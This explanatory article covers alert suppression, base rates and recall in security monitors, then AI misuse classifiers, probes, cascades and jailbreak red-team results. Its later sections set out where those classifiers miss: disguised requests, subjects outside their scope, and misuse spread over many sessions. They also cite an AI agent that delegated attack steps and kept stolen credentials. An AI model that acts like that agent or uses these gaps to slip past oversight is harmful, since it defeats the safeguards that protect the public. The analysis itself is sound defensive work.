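# How suppressing false alarms changes what automated misuse and anomaly monitors miss

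## How false alarms are suppressed and what that does to detection

An automated monitor watches a stream of events and raises an alert when one may be harmful. Companies monitor traffic on their computer networks, banks monitor payments, developers of automated cars monitor the road ahead, and AI companies monitor conversations with their models. Harmful events are rare in all these settings, so even a small error rate on ordinary events produces many false alarms, which someone has to deal with. Operators usually suppress alerts by raising the score needed to trigger one, writing exceptions for known nuisances, showing staff only the top of a ranked list, or closing alerts after a glance. These steps remove false alarms, but they also remove some alerts about harmful events, and which ones are lost depends on how the operator suppresses alerts.

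Writers on the subject use the same words for different quantities, so the terms need defining first. A *true event* is a harmful event of the kind the monitor is meant to find, such as a network break-in or a payment with a stolen card. An *alert* is the monitor's signal that an event may be harmful and needs a response. A *false alarm*, or false positive, is an alert on a harmless event. The *base rate* is the share of all events that are true events. *Recall* is the share of true events that the monitor flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless events that it flags. *Precision* is the share of alerts that concern true events. *Suppression* is any step taken to reduce false alarms that keeps an alert from arising or from reaching someone who would act on it.

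Suppose a monitor examines 1,000,000 events a day, 20 of which it should flag. Its recall is 90%, so on an average day it flags 18 of the 20. Its false-positive rate is 1%, so it also flags about 10,000 of the 999,980 harmless events. Only 18 of the day's roughly 10,018 alerts are correct. Precision is therefore 0.18%, or about one correct alert in 560, even though the monitor correctly ignores 99% of harmless events.

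### What "99% false positives" measures

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 21 practitioners from seven security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. A lead analyst told them, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives", and added that staff still had to look at them. The analyst's figure implies a precision of about 1%, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct. It is not the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless events that trigger an alarm.

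At a precision of 1%, the 18 true alerts in the running example would be among 1,800 alerts in total. The other 1,782 would be false, which is a false-positive rate of about 0.18% across the 999,980 harmless events. A monitor can therefore raise no alert on more than 99.8% of harmless events even when 99% of its alerts are false.

Research papers do not always use "false alarm rate" to mean the same thing. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, defines it as the share of harmless events that set off an alarm. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) uses it for the share of alarms that are false, so its "86% false alarm rate" means a precision of 14%. Axelsson also uses the second sense when he says that a 50% false alarm rate among 100 alarms would be intolerable. Anyone comparing figures from two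 sources has to check which denominator each one uses.

Interviewees also distinguished between two kinds of alert within the 99%. An incident responder at another centre separated false alarms, which fire when nothing relevant to security has happened, from *benign triggers*, which correctly match a rule but turn out to come from legitimate activity. A manager at a third centre gave the example of rules that detect outdated, vulnerable versions of Java. These rules are right every time, but they produce a flood of alerts because many companies run old versions. The same manager described a customer that sells some kind of drop-down table. "Drop table" is also a database command used in SQL injection, an attack in which an intruder slips commands into a website's database queries. Each sale set off the injection alarm, and the centre could not turn that rule off.

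A benign trigger lowers precision like any other false alarm, because the event behind it is not harmful, but it needs a different remedy. A more careful rule could probably tell a furniture order from a database command. However, the incident responder described many of these alerts as legitimate activity that looks exactly as malware would, and no refinement of a rule can separate the two. Only knowledge of the organisation can, and the obvious way to use it is to write an exception for a particular server, program or hour. The exception then also covers an intruder who works from that server or at that hour.

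Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the 99% consists mostly of benign triggers and does not necessarily measure how well the technology performs. This may well be right, but the evidence is thin. The figure came from an analyst at one centre, and the judgement that most alerts are benign triggers came from a responder at another, who was speaking from experience. Nobody sorted a batch of alerts to check. In the survey of 20 practitioners that preceded the interviews, one respondent reported one real threat per 100 alerts investigated (1%), while another with roughly the same job reported 50 legitimate alerts in 200 (25%).

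### Precision and the base rate

The link between these quantities takes only a little algebra. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate, and let the monitor examine *N* events. Of these, *bN* are true events, and the monitor flags *rbN* of them. The remaining (1 − *b*)*N* are harmless, and the monitor flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of those. Precision is the number of true alerts divided by the number of all alerts, and *N* cancels:

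$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

In the running example, *b* is 0.00002, *r* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.01, which gives a precision of 0.0018, the 0.18% from before. When *b* is very small, precision is close to *br*/*f*, so halving the base rate roughly halves precision even if the monitor doesn't change. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the same formula and warns that where true cases are 1% of all events, a system can have 99% accuracy (the share of events it classifies correctly) and detect none of them. In the running example, a monitor that never raised an alert would have 99.998% accuracy.

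The relation is easier to handle as odds. The odds that an alert is true (true alerts divided by false ones) equal the odds of a true event before any alert, *b*/(1 − *b*), multiplied by *r*/*f*. This last term, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the monitor is to flag a true event than a harmless one. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools that predict whether a released defendant will commit violence, calculates that at a base rate of 1% this ratio must reach 99 before a flag is right half the time. The monitor in the running example has a ratio of 90, so 48% of its alerts would be correct at that base rate. At a base rate of 20 in a million, it would need a ratio of nearly 50,000 for half its alerts to be correct.

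Axelsson applied this reasoning to intrusion detection. He assumed that a small installation with a few tens of workstations and one security officer produces 1,000,000 audit records a day and has two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records. The base rate is therefore 2 in 100,000 records, the same as in the running example. The first three rows below show the resulting precisions, and the last row is the running example.

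| Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | about 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | about 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | about 2% |
| 90% | 1 in 100 | about 0.18% |

In Axelsson's calculation, lowering recall by thirty percentage points reduces precision by eight points, while raising the false-positive rate a hundredfold eliminates nearly all of it. He concluded that an intrusion detector's performance is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions. He assumed the base rate of intrusions and called it subjective, but a recent measurement at least suggests that attacks are rare. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of one large operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true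 attack.

Axelsson also calculated the probability that an event without an alarm is harmless. It is close to 1 whatever the recall, and he saw no cause for concern in it. The result is less reassuring for anyone who wants to know what a monitor misses, because the probability barely changes with the number of misses. In the running example, about 990,000 events go unflagged on an average day, and two of them are true events. If the monitor missed all twenty true events, more than 99.99% of the unflagged events would still be harmless. A quick look through the unflagged events would not distinguish the two cases. Telling them apart requires deliberately sampling enough unflagged events to account for how rare true events are.

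### What a limited staff gains

The work a monitor creates depends on how many decisions it makes as well as on its false-positive rate. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), a test of detectors for industrial plants, describes a detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. A false-positive rate of 1% then means about 29 false alarms a day, which one operator could investigate, and 0.1% means about three. In the running example, the monitor makes a million decisions, so the same 1% rate produces 10,000 false alarms. Misuse is also rarer in deployment than in research test sets. For this reason, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids F1, a score that combines precision and recall and changes with the share of harmful cases. It instead reports recall within a false-positive budget that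 represents the capacity to review alarms.

Suppose the staff in the running example can review 500 alerts a day. If they choose 500 at random from the 10,018, they will find about 0.9 true events on average (500 × 18 / 10,018). So although the monitor flags 90% of true events, the organisation finds only about 4.5% of them.

If a filter between the monitor and the staff removes 95% of the false alerts and, by mistake, 5% of the true ones, about 500 false alerts and 17.1 true ones remain each day. The staff can review 500 of these 517 alerts, and they find about 16.5 true events a day, up from 0.9 without the filter. The filter discards 0.9 of a true alert each day, but the number found still rises about eighteenfold.

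Whether the filter helps depends on how many alerts the staff can read. If they could read all 10,018, the filter would only do harm, cutting the true events found from 18 to 17.1. It helps when they can read fewer than about 9,500 a day, and few organisations with such a monitor would have anywhere near that capacity. An operator who suppresses nothing, because any alert might be real, still misses the true events left unread in the queue.

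Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020), in *SAIBERSOC*, tested a version of this with people. They had 124 students work in 63 groups as junior analysts, using the tools of a real security operations centre at a European university. Some groups saw alerts from the detection software's default rules. For the others, the researchers had switched off 2,753 policy rules (14% of the active set), such as those that report the use of chat programs or the anonymity network Tor. The researchers injected two simulated attacks into recorded background traffic. One set off many high-priority alerts and the other exactly one. Groups with the reduced rule set had about three times the odds of reporting the attack with the single alert. The difference for the other attack was too small to distinguish from chance. This pattern makes sense, because an attack that sets off only one alert is the easiest to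 miss among many unrelated alerts.

Still, this evidence is modest. The analysts were students who knew that at least one attack was coming, and there were only two attacks. More important, the researchers removed only rules that neither attack would trip. That suited their purpose, which was to test whether their method could detect a small change in a centre's performance, but it means the experiment shows the benefit of suppression without testing whether suppression causes missed attacks.

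The 2023 controlled experiment tested how a high share of false alerts affects the person reading them. Its 51 usable participants, most of them recruited through university computing lists and courses, each judged 50 simulated login alarms, of which 25 were false for one group and 43 for the other. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of true alarms they escalated for investigation. The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer, and the median precision of its escalations was 33%, against 80% in the other group.

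The base rate probably explains most of that gap in precision again. A participant who escalated five in six true alarms and one in five false ones would reach a precision of about 81% in the first group and about 40% in the second, even though they judged individual alarms equally well in both. The extra time is the more important result, because a short-handed team has little time to spare. Whether people also become worse at recognising true alarms may depend on how rare those are. The paper cites earlier work on phishing emails in which detection suffered only when 99% of the signals were false, and the running example is well beyond that level.

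### Equal recall, unequal losses

The arithmetic so far treats all true events as alike. Axelsson acknowledged that his own model does not distinguish between kinds of intrusion or allow for some being harder to detect than others. He also noted that in a large evaluation of intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US defence research agency, detection rates fell sharply for previously unknown kinds of attack. A single recall figure averages over such differences, and suppressing false alarms can widen them a great deal without changing the figure much.

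Suppose that 18 of the 20 true events each day are of a common kind, such as password guessing by outsiders, and 2 are of a rare kind, such as employees copying out confidential files. The monitor flags 90% of each kind. Two operators want fewer alerts. One discards a random tenth of all alerts, while the other decides that alerts about file copying are a nuisance and discards all of them.

| | Common kind found (of 18) | Rare kind found (of 2) | Overall recall |
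|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 16.2 | 1.8 | 90% |
| Operator drops a random tenth of alerts | 14.6 | 1.6 | 81% |
| Operator drops every alert of the rare kind | 16.2 | 0 | 81% |

Both operators end with a recall of 81%. Only one of them will ever catch an employee copying files.

In general, overall recall is a weighted sum. If *w*ₖ is the share of true events that belong to kind *k*, and *r*ₖ is the recall on that kind, then

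$$R = \sum_k w_k\, r_k$$

Dropping a random tenth of alerts gives an overall recall of 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.81. Dropping all alerts of the rare kind gives the same overall recall, 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81. The weights, 0.9 and 0.1, reflect how often each kind occurs, not how much damage it does. If a kind makes up one true event in a thousand, an operator can miss every event of that kind and overall recall will fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which no ordinary test would detect.

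A *random miss* is a missed true event of a kind that the monitor usually catches, and a *systematic miss* is one of a kind that it always misses. A *blind spot* is a kind of event, a place or a period in which every miss is systematic. The difference matters when events repeat. Under random dropping, each case of file copying has a 19% chance of being missed. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing ten cases in a row is below one in ten million, so a persistent offender gets caught and the operator learns that the problem exists. In a blind spot, the monitor misses all ten cases, so the operator learns nothing and an intruder who discovers the gap can keep using it. Ndichu and colleagues similarly note that overloaded analysts' blanket suppression rules create blind spots that sophisticated attackers can exploit.

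A blind spot can still be a reasonable choice. The university in the SAIBERSOC experiment has an open network, and its security team had no interest in who used Tor or chat programs, so the rules that reported them only distracted the team. The operator knew what the monitor would no longer report. A blind spot is more likely to cause trouble when it is an undocumented side effect, or when circumstances change and the old decision stays in place.

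Setting a limit on losses does not rule this out. Ndichu and colleagues define the aim of an alert filter as minimising the share of malicious alerts it suppresses while suppressing at least a target share of all alerts. They report that production systems typically tolerate losing less than 2% of malicious alerts, a stricter limit than the 5% in the running example. But the 2% is an average over all kinds of malicious alert. If one kind makes up one in sixty malicious alerts, a filter can discard every alert of that kind and stay within the limit, provided it discards no other malicious alerts. This could easily happen unintentionally, because many of the filters in their survey learn from analysts' past decisions. If analysts have habitually closed a certain kind of alert as harmless, the filter will learn to do the same.

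### The ways operators suppress alerts

Operators have seven main ways to cut the number of alerts, and many organisations use several at once.

- Higher threshold: the operator raises the score that an event must reach before the monitor alerts.
- Second check: another monitor examines only what an earlier one flagged, and an alert goes out only if it agrees; monitors in series like this form a *cascade*.
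- Exclusion: the operator writes an exception that stops a rule from alerting in a named circumstance, such as traffic from one server.
- Ranking or grouping: software sorts alerts by estimated importance or merges related ones into a single case, and staff work down from the top.
- Cap: the operator fixes how many alerts the system may produce or pass on in a given period, and the rest go nowhere.
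- Delay or masked area: the system waits before it acts on a signal, or ignores signals from a set place or time.
- Closure by a person: a reviewer judges that an alert needs no further action and closes it.

An exclusion produces systematic misses by design. Whether the other operations do too depends on the details. Axelsson describes raising a threshold as a trade in which the false alarm rate and the detection rate fall together. The same threshold applies to every event, but it can affect some kinds of true events more than others because they score differently. If file copying always scores a little below password guessing, a modest rise in the threshold can remove all file copying alerts without anyone having decided to give them up. A cap that keeps a random selection of alerts causes random misses. If the system instead passes on the first 500 alerts of the day and drops the rest,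 it misses whatever happens in the evening, at least on busy days.

When a second check follows a monitor, their recalls multiply. If the monitor flags 90% of true events and the check passes 95% of those, the combined recall is 85.5%, and no later stage can recover an event that the monitor failed to flag. The filter in the running example is a check of this type. Ndichu and colleagues distinguish such filtering, which works on existing alerts, from threshold changes, which stop alerts from arising. Losses from filtering are easier to count later because a filter can keep the alerts it discards, and someone can review a sample of them. An event that stayed under the threshold leaves no alert, so there may be nothing to review unless the system also stores scores.

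Delaying the response to a signal is a compromise between acting on every signal and acting on none. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same base-rate problem as Axelsson: responding to every signal is costly because so many are false, but ignoring them all makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies, which give an operator time to see whether further evidence supports a suspicion. Waiting makes it harder to prevent brief harmful events, which may be over before the operator responds.

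In the last step of the chain, a person closes the alert, and pressures on staff affect how they do it. Alahmadi and colleagues note that some security operations centres assess analysts by the number of tickets they close, which rewards quick dismissal. By contrast, their interviews found that analysts at firms that monitor other companies' networks tended to pass too many alerts to the customer, to be on the safe side, which left the customer to deal with the false alarms. Lax responses to alarms were a known weakness before computer networks existed. Axelsson cites a 1948 text for the old advice that an intruder should tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms and likely to be lax.

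The best-known loss at this stage is the 2013 theft of card data from the US retailer Target. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, Target had installed a $1.6 million malware detector some months earlier. The detector raised an alarm and Target's monitoring team in Bangalore escalated it, so a count of what the monitor flagged would record a success, but the team in Minneapolis took no action. Target's security staff had also switched off a function that could have deleted the malicious file automatically, a common precaution when people don't trust a tool's alarms enough to let it interrupt the business.

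## Classifiers that screen AI conversations for misuse

AI companies screen conversations with their models for dangerous requests, such as one for instructions to make a nerve agent. They use classifiers, programs that score how likely a text is to be harmful. When the score passes a threshold, the system refuses the request or cuts off the answer without waiting for a person to agree, because a dangerous answer has to be blocked within seconds. Companies also send some flagged conversations to staff, who can close an account or refer a case to the police. A false alarm here deprives a user of an answer, whereas in a security operations centre it takes up an analyst's time.

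### How a classifier scores an exchange

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described its first system of this kind in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The "constitution" is a written set of rules about what counts as harmful, which the company uses to generate artificial training examples. One classifier read the user's prompt and another read the model's response without the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced this pair with a single classifier that judges the whole *exchange*, meaning the prompt and response together. It scores the prompt first, then uses the prompt as context to score each new batch of tokens (words or parts of words) as the model writes its response. If the score crosses the threshold at any point, the user gets no more of the response.

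A full classifier is itself a language model and costs a good deal to run. A *linear probe* is much cheaper because it reuses numbers that the guarded model has already computed. At each token *t* the model produces a long list of internal values, its activations, written ψₜ. The probe multiplies each value by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant *b*, and so obtains a raw score. In training, Cunningham and colleagues average this score over the last *M* = 16 tokens:

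$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\left(W^\top \psi_{t-k} + b\right)$$

In use, the classifier replaces the 16-token window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, since this needs only one stored number. Both kinds of averaging suppress false alarms. Suppose harmless tokens score −4 and the threshold is 0. Without averaging, a single stray token at +8 would trigger a refusal, but the average over a 16-token window containing it is only −3.25, which is below the threshold.

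The training method also aims to reduce false alarms. Each training label covers a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may open with innocent sentences, which ordinary training would teach the probe to flag. Cunningham and colleagues instead give the most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. A high score on a harmless exchange therefore carries a heavy penalty, which is appropriate because one flag blocks everything that follows. They estimate that such a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

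How a probe combines its token scores also determines what it misses. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), using probes that read only the prompt and look for requests for help with cyberattacks. A simple probe that averaged scores over the whole prompt missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% of attacks in very long ones, where the harmful passage was a tiny part of the average. One that relied on the highest-scoring tokens missed no attacks in long prompts but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The team's chosen design averages scores over runs of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of attacks in long prompts and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts.

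### Thresholds set by a refusal budget

Anthropic sets its thresholds using harmless traffic. Cunningham and colleagues ran their classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and chose thresholds at which the system would refuse 0.1% of the conversations. With 100,000 conversations, an operator would sort them by score and put the threshold just below the hundredth-highest score. The operator doesn't have to label the conversations first, because at the running example's base rate of 20 in a million, only about two of the 100,000 would be true events, and treating those two as harmless would barely move the threshold.

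A budget of this kind fixes the false-positive rate but sets no minimum for recall. A classifier that is bad at separating harmful from harmless text can stay within the same 0.1% as a good one and catch far fewer true events. The budget also only roughly predicts the refusal rate on live traffic. Three systems that Anthropic calibrated against the 0.1% mark on WildChat refused 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036% of queries in production.

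The system Anthropic finished in January 2026 refused 0.05% of queries in a month of production traffic. That is about a third less than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured on production traffic for their own version of the older design. Anthropic reports a larger fall, of about seven-eighths, from its first system. Those 2025 classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the company's chat service. This figure is hard to compare with the newer system's because it counts conversations, each of which may contain several queries. It also rests on about 19 conversations, so chance alone could put the true figure anywhere between roughly 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points.

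Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind used weights instead of a fixed budget. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of error rates, in which false alarms on ordinary prompts weigh 50 and missed attacks weigh 5, so one extra percentage point of false alarms counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. But at 20 true events per million prompts, one point of false alarms is about 10,000 prompts, while ten points of missed attacks is two attacks. One missed attack therefore counts as much as about 5,000 false alarms.

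The team also gave a weight of 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions, such as one from someone studying a past break-in. However, these questions did not affect the choice of threshold, because the team set it using validation data that contained only ordinary prompts and short attacks.

### Passing suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier

Running a strong classifier on every exchange takes a lot of computation, and almost every exchange is harmless. Both laboratories therefore first run a classifier that needs little computation, and send only part of the traffic to a stronger one. The first stage can flag exchanges fairly freely, because a false alarm there uses some computing time but doesn't cause a refusal.

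Take the running example of a million exchanges a day, of which 20 are true events. Suppose that the first stage flags 95% of the true events and 5% of the harmless exchanges. It passes on 19 true events and about 50,000 harmless exchanges. The second stage then keeps 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones, which leaves 17.1 true events and about 500 false alarms. The false-positive rates multiply just as the recalls do:

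$$\text{recall} = 0.95 \times 0.90 = 85.5\% \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = 0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.05\%$$

The likelihood ratios also multiply, so 19 for the first stage and 90 for the second give a combined ratio of 1,710. Precision is still only 3.3%, which means the system refuses about 29 harmless exchanges for each harmful one it refuses.

This multiplication is valid if the second stage's rates were measured on the exchanges that the first stage passes to it. If they were measured on all traffic, the result can be badly wrong, because an exchange that looks suspicious to one classifier is likely to look suspicious to another. Suppose the second stage alone flags 1% of all harmless exchanges. If its false alarms are independent of the first stage's, the cascade refuses 0.05% of harmless exchanges. If the first stage also flags every exchange in that 1%, the cascade refuses the full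 1%, twenty times as many.

Overlapping misses, by contrast, raise recall. If the second stage alone catches 90% of all true events, the cascade catches 85.5% when the two stages miss events independently. It catches 90% if the first stage misses only events that the second would miss anyway, and 85% if the two never miss the same event. Correlated errors therefore do little direct damage to recall, but they reduce it indirectly by adding false alarms. An operator whose cascade refuses 1% instead of 0.05% must raise a threshold to get back within budget, which lowers recall.

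Multiplying the stages' average recalls can also hide low recall on one kind of event. Suppose both stages catch every true event of an easy kind, but on a hard kind the first catches 90% and the second 80%. If the two kinds are equally common, the stages average 95% and 90% as before. The cascade's overall recall is 86%, close to the 85.5% that multiplying the averages gives, but its recall on the hard kind is only 72%.

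Anthropic's finished system has similar numbers to the worked example, but its logic differs slightly. The probe scores every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The final score for an escalated exchange is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's, so a very high probe score can outweigh a slightly low classifier score. The system refuses about one in 110 escalated exchanges. Because the final decision uses the probe's score a second time, multiplying the two classifiers' separate rates would not give the system's rates, which have to be measured on the whole system.

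Adding scores helps most when the two classifiers make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores matched the Haiku classifier's scores less closely than those of another separate classifier did, and that combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone. They measured this on attempted *jailbreaks*, requests designed to get a model past its safeguards. The result therefore applies to attacks that both classifiers miss, and the false alarms they share on ordinary traffic could follow a different pattern.

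Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade in which a probe first scores each prompt. The probe lets prompts with low scores through, flags those with high scores, and sends only the rest to a language model. For example, if the probe flags 60% of attacks itself and sends another 35% to the language model, which flags 90% of those, recall is 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.90 = 91.5%. In their tests, a cascade that sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash made slightly fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error ranges overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

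The table compares Anthropic's successive designs. The last column counts "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning methods that hired testers used to get detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Queries refused in production | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
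| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The finished system clearly costs less to run. It also refuses more than the two designs before it, but the evidence that it catches more is weak. At the first design's rate, testers would be expected to find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The refusal figure is more reliable because it comes from a *shadow deployment*, in which the system scored live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 without acting on its decisions.

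### From test prompts to real misuse

The vulnerability counts measure how often a determined tester finds a method that works repeatedly, which is different from recall. Anthropic's closest equivalent to recall comes from a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges that testers produced, in which the best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. All these exchanges concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

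Kramár and colleagues give separate rates for each kind of test prompt. The table compares their chosen probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they instructed to act as a classifier.

| Test set | Flagged by the probe | Flagged by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless: ordinary coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless: very long coding prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless: security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
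| Harmless: long-running security conversations | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Attacks: short requests | 91% | 91% |
| Attacks: requests inside very long prompts | 97% | 94% |
| Attacks: conversations that turn malicious | 74% | 86% |
| Attacks: known jailbreaks | 98% | 91% |
| Attacks: requests that a model has disguised | 58% | 79% |

The probe's recall depends on the mix of attacks it faces, so an operator can't quote a single figure. If nine in ten real attacks were short requests and the rest were conversations that turn malicious, the probe would catch about 90% of attacks. If those proportions were reversed, it would catch about 76%. The proportions in a test set reflect what its makers chose to write, and nobody knows the proportions in live traffic.

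A month of live traffic gives a very precise refusal rate but not recall, because no one has established which of the unflagged exchanges were harmful. Tests could understate or overstate recall on real misuse. A person who asks bluntly for help with a crime is easier to catch than a tester who is paid to persist, but a well-funded group may take more care than any tester.

Misuse found by other means offers a partial check on classifiers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists detection tools, an enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources as ways the company learns of concerning activity. When a partner reports a case, investigators can look up whether a classifier had flagged it. But such cases are a poor sample. In a statement carried by the US radio station WDBO, Anthropic said the cases it publishes "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones.

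### Harms outside the classifier's subject

Classifiers systematically miss some misuse because they were never meant to catch it. Anthropic's January 2026 system covers the four kinds of weapon named above, and the Gemini probes cover cyberattacks. A classifier trained to recognise weapons chemistry is unlikely to give a high score to a plan for defrauding pensioners, however openly the user asks for it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including influence operations, surveillance and fraud.

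A narrow first stage can create the same kind of gap inside a broader system. According to Cunningham and colleagues, systems that OpenAI described in 2025 begin with a fast classifier that determines only whether the content concerns biology, and they run the expensive check only if it does. This is a sensible way to save money, but content that the first classifier wrongly labels as unrelated to biology never gets the second check.

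Companies can and do add more classifiers. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* mentions safeguards in the model Claude Opus 4.7 that block high-risk cybersecurity requests. But the refusals add up. If ten classifiers, each covering one subject, each refuse a different 0.05% of traffic, together they refuse 0.5%. That is more than the 0.38% that, according to Cunningham and colleagues, made the 2025 system hard to deploy. A company that holds total refusals constant must either leave some subjects uncovered or accept lower recall on each.

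### Misuse spread over many requests

An operation can also consist of many requests that each look harmless. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) cites an example from Anthropic's threat report. In an operation against roughly 50 organisations, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Requests made with a stolen company key look ordinary individually. A classifier that judges each exchange separately will miss such an operation, however high its recall on exchanges that are harmful in themselves.

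A monitor can identify attackers more reliably by looking at an account's requests together. Suppose that 20 accounts in a million belong to attackers, and that an attacker is three times as likely as any other user to make a certain type of request. That request has a likelihood ratio of 3, but the ratio must be nearly 50,000 for half of the monitor's alarms to be correct. Ten such requests from one account would have a combined ratio of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, if they were independent evidence. In practice they aren't independent, since a security consultant might make all ten for a client. The combined ratio is then much lower, and the monitor will raise false alarms about consultants.

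A monitor can combine evidence from several exchanges only if those exchanges are stored. Many companies in regulated industries had bought *zero data retention*, an arrangement under which the AI company analyses each exchange and then discards it. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep all exchanges with its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, for 30 days. Customers objected, Metz reported for Bloomberg in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. In a September 2026 announcement, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic argued that retention is needed because sophisticated misuse can span many sessions and accounts. It proposed a compromise in which the customer stores the data.

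Enterprise Frontier Safeguards opened as a public beta on 23 November 2026. The customer keeps encrypted records of its exchanges in its own cloud storage. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of these records for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, signs of stolen credentials, and customers' AI agents that go beyond what their users intended. According to Metz, Anthropic's software runs occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data and creates a "Safety Case" when it finds a worrying pattern. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that this record lists the harm category, the case's status and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, but contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team reviews the transcripts and reports back. Anthropic also receives an alert, but its staff cannot read the exchanges.

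The decision to close an alert thus moves from the AI company to the customer. This helps because only the customer knows whether its own staff had permission to test a database for weaknesses. However, Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that the customer now also needs staff to handle the alert queue. Their workload is hard to predict because Anthropic's announcement gives neither a recall nor a false-alarm rate.

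The arrangement works better against misuse that harms the customer, such as use of a stolen key, than against misuse by the customer's own management, who could simply close the case. Anthropic would still know that an alert had occurred, but it could not check the explanation. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the arrangement covers requests through Anthropic's main programming interface but does not automatically extend to uploaded files, batch job results or sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts. The magazine adds that the customer's own team cannot directly read the stored safety records, so reviewers presumably have to find the flagged transcripts in their company's other logs.

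To address the same problem, OpenAI was testing a system called Private Safety Processing with early customers in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The system also looks for patterns across related interactions, and it sends OpenAI a narrowly defined signal without the underlying text.

### Specialists and the case against over-refusal

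Better averaging and a longer memory do not eliminate false alarms from legitimate specialist work, because a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may ask the same question about a pathogen. In the Gemini tests, the chosen probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts but 6.7% of harmless security questions. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their separate classifiers did.

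A classifier with a low overall refusal rate can still seriously inconvenience a few people. Suppose that one exchange in a thousand is about specialist biology, and that a classifier refuses 20% of those and 0.03% of everything else. The overall refusal rate is only about 0.05%, but a biologist who loses one answer in five will probably stop using the product for work, including some that protects the public.

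The objection is stronger when harmful exchanges are rarer. If only one exchange in ten million were harmful, the worked cascade would refuse about 5,800 harmless exchanges for each harmful one, instead of 29. That could still be worthwhile where a miss might contribute to mass killing, but not where it would allow only a minor fraud. The trade-off from each increase in strictness matters more than the average trade-off. Raising the refusal rate from 0.05% to 0.38% would add about 3,300 refusals per million exchanges, and no published figure shows how much real misuse that would stop. A strict classifier stops no misuse if a company cannot afford to deploy it or if it drives customers away.

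Users who are refused complain straight away, while a harmful exchange that gets through usually produces no complaint. An operator who adjusts the classifier's threshold in response to complaints will therefore tend to raise it, and the classifier will miss more of the harmful requests that resemble specialist work.

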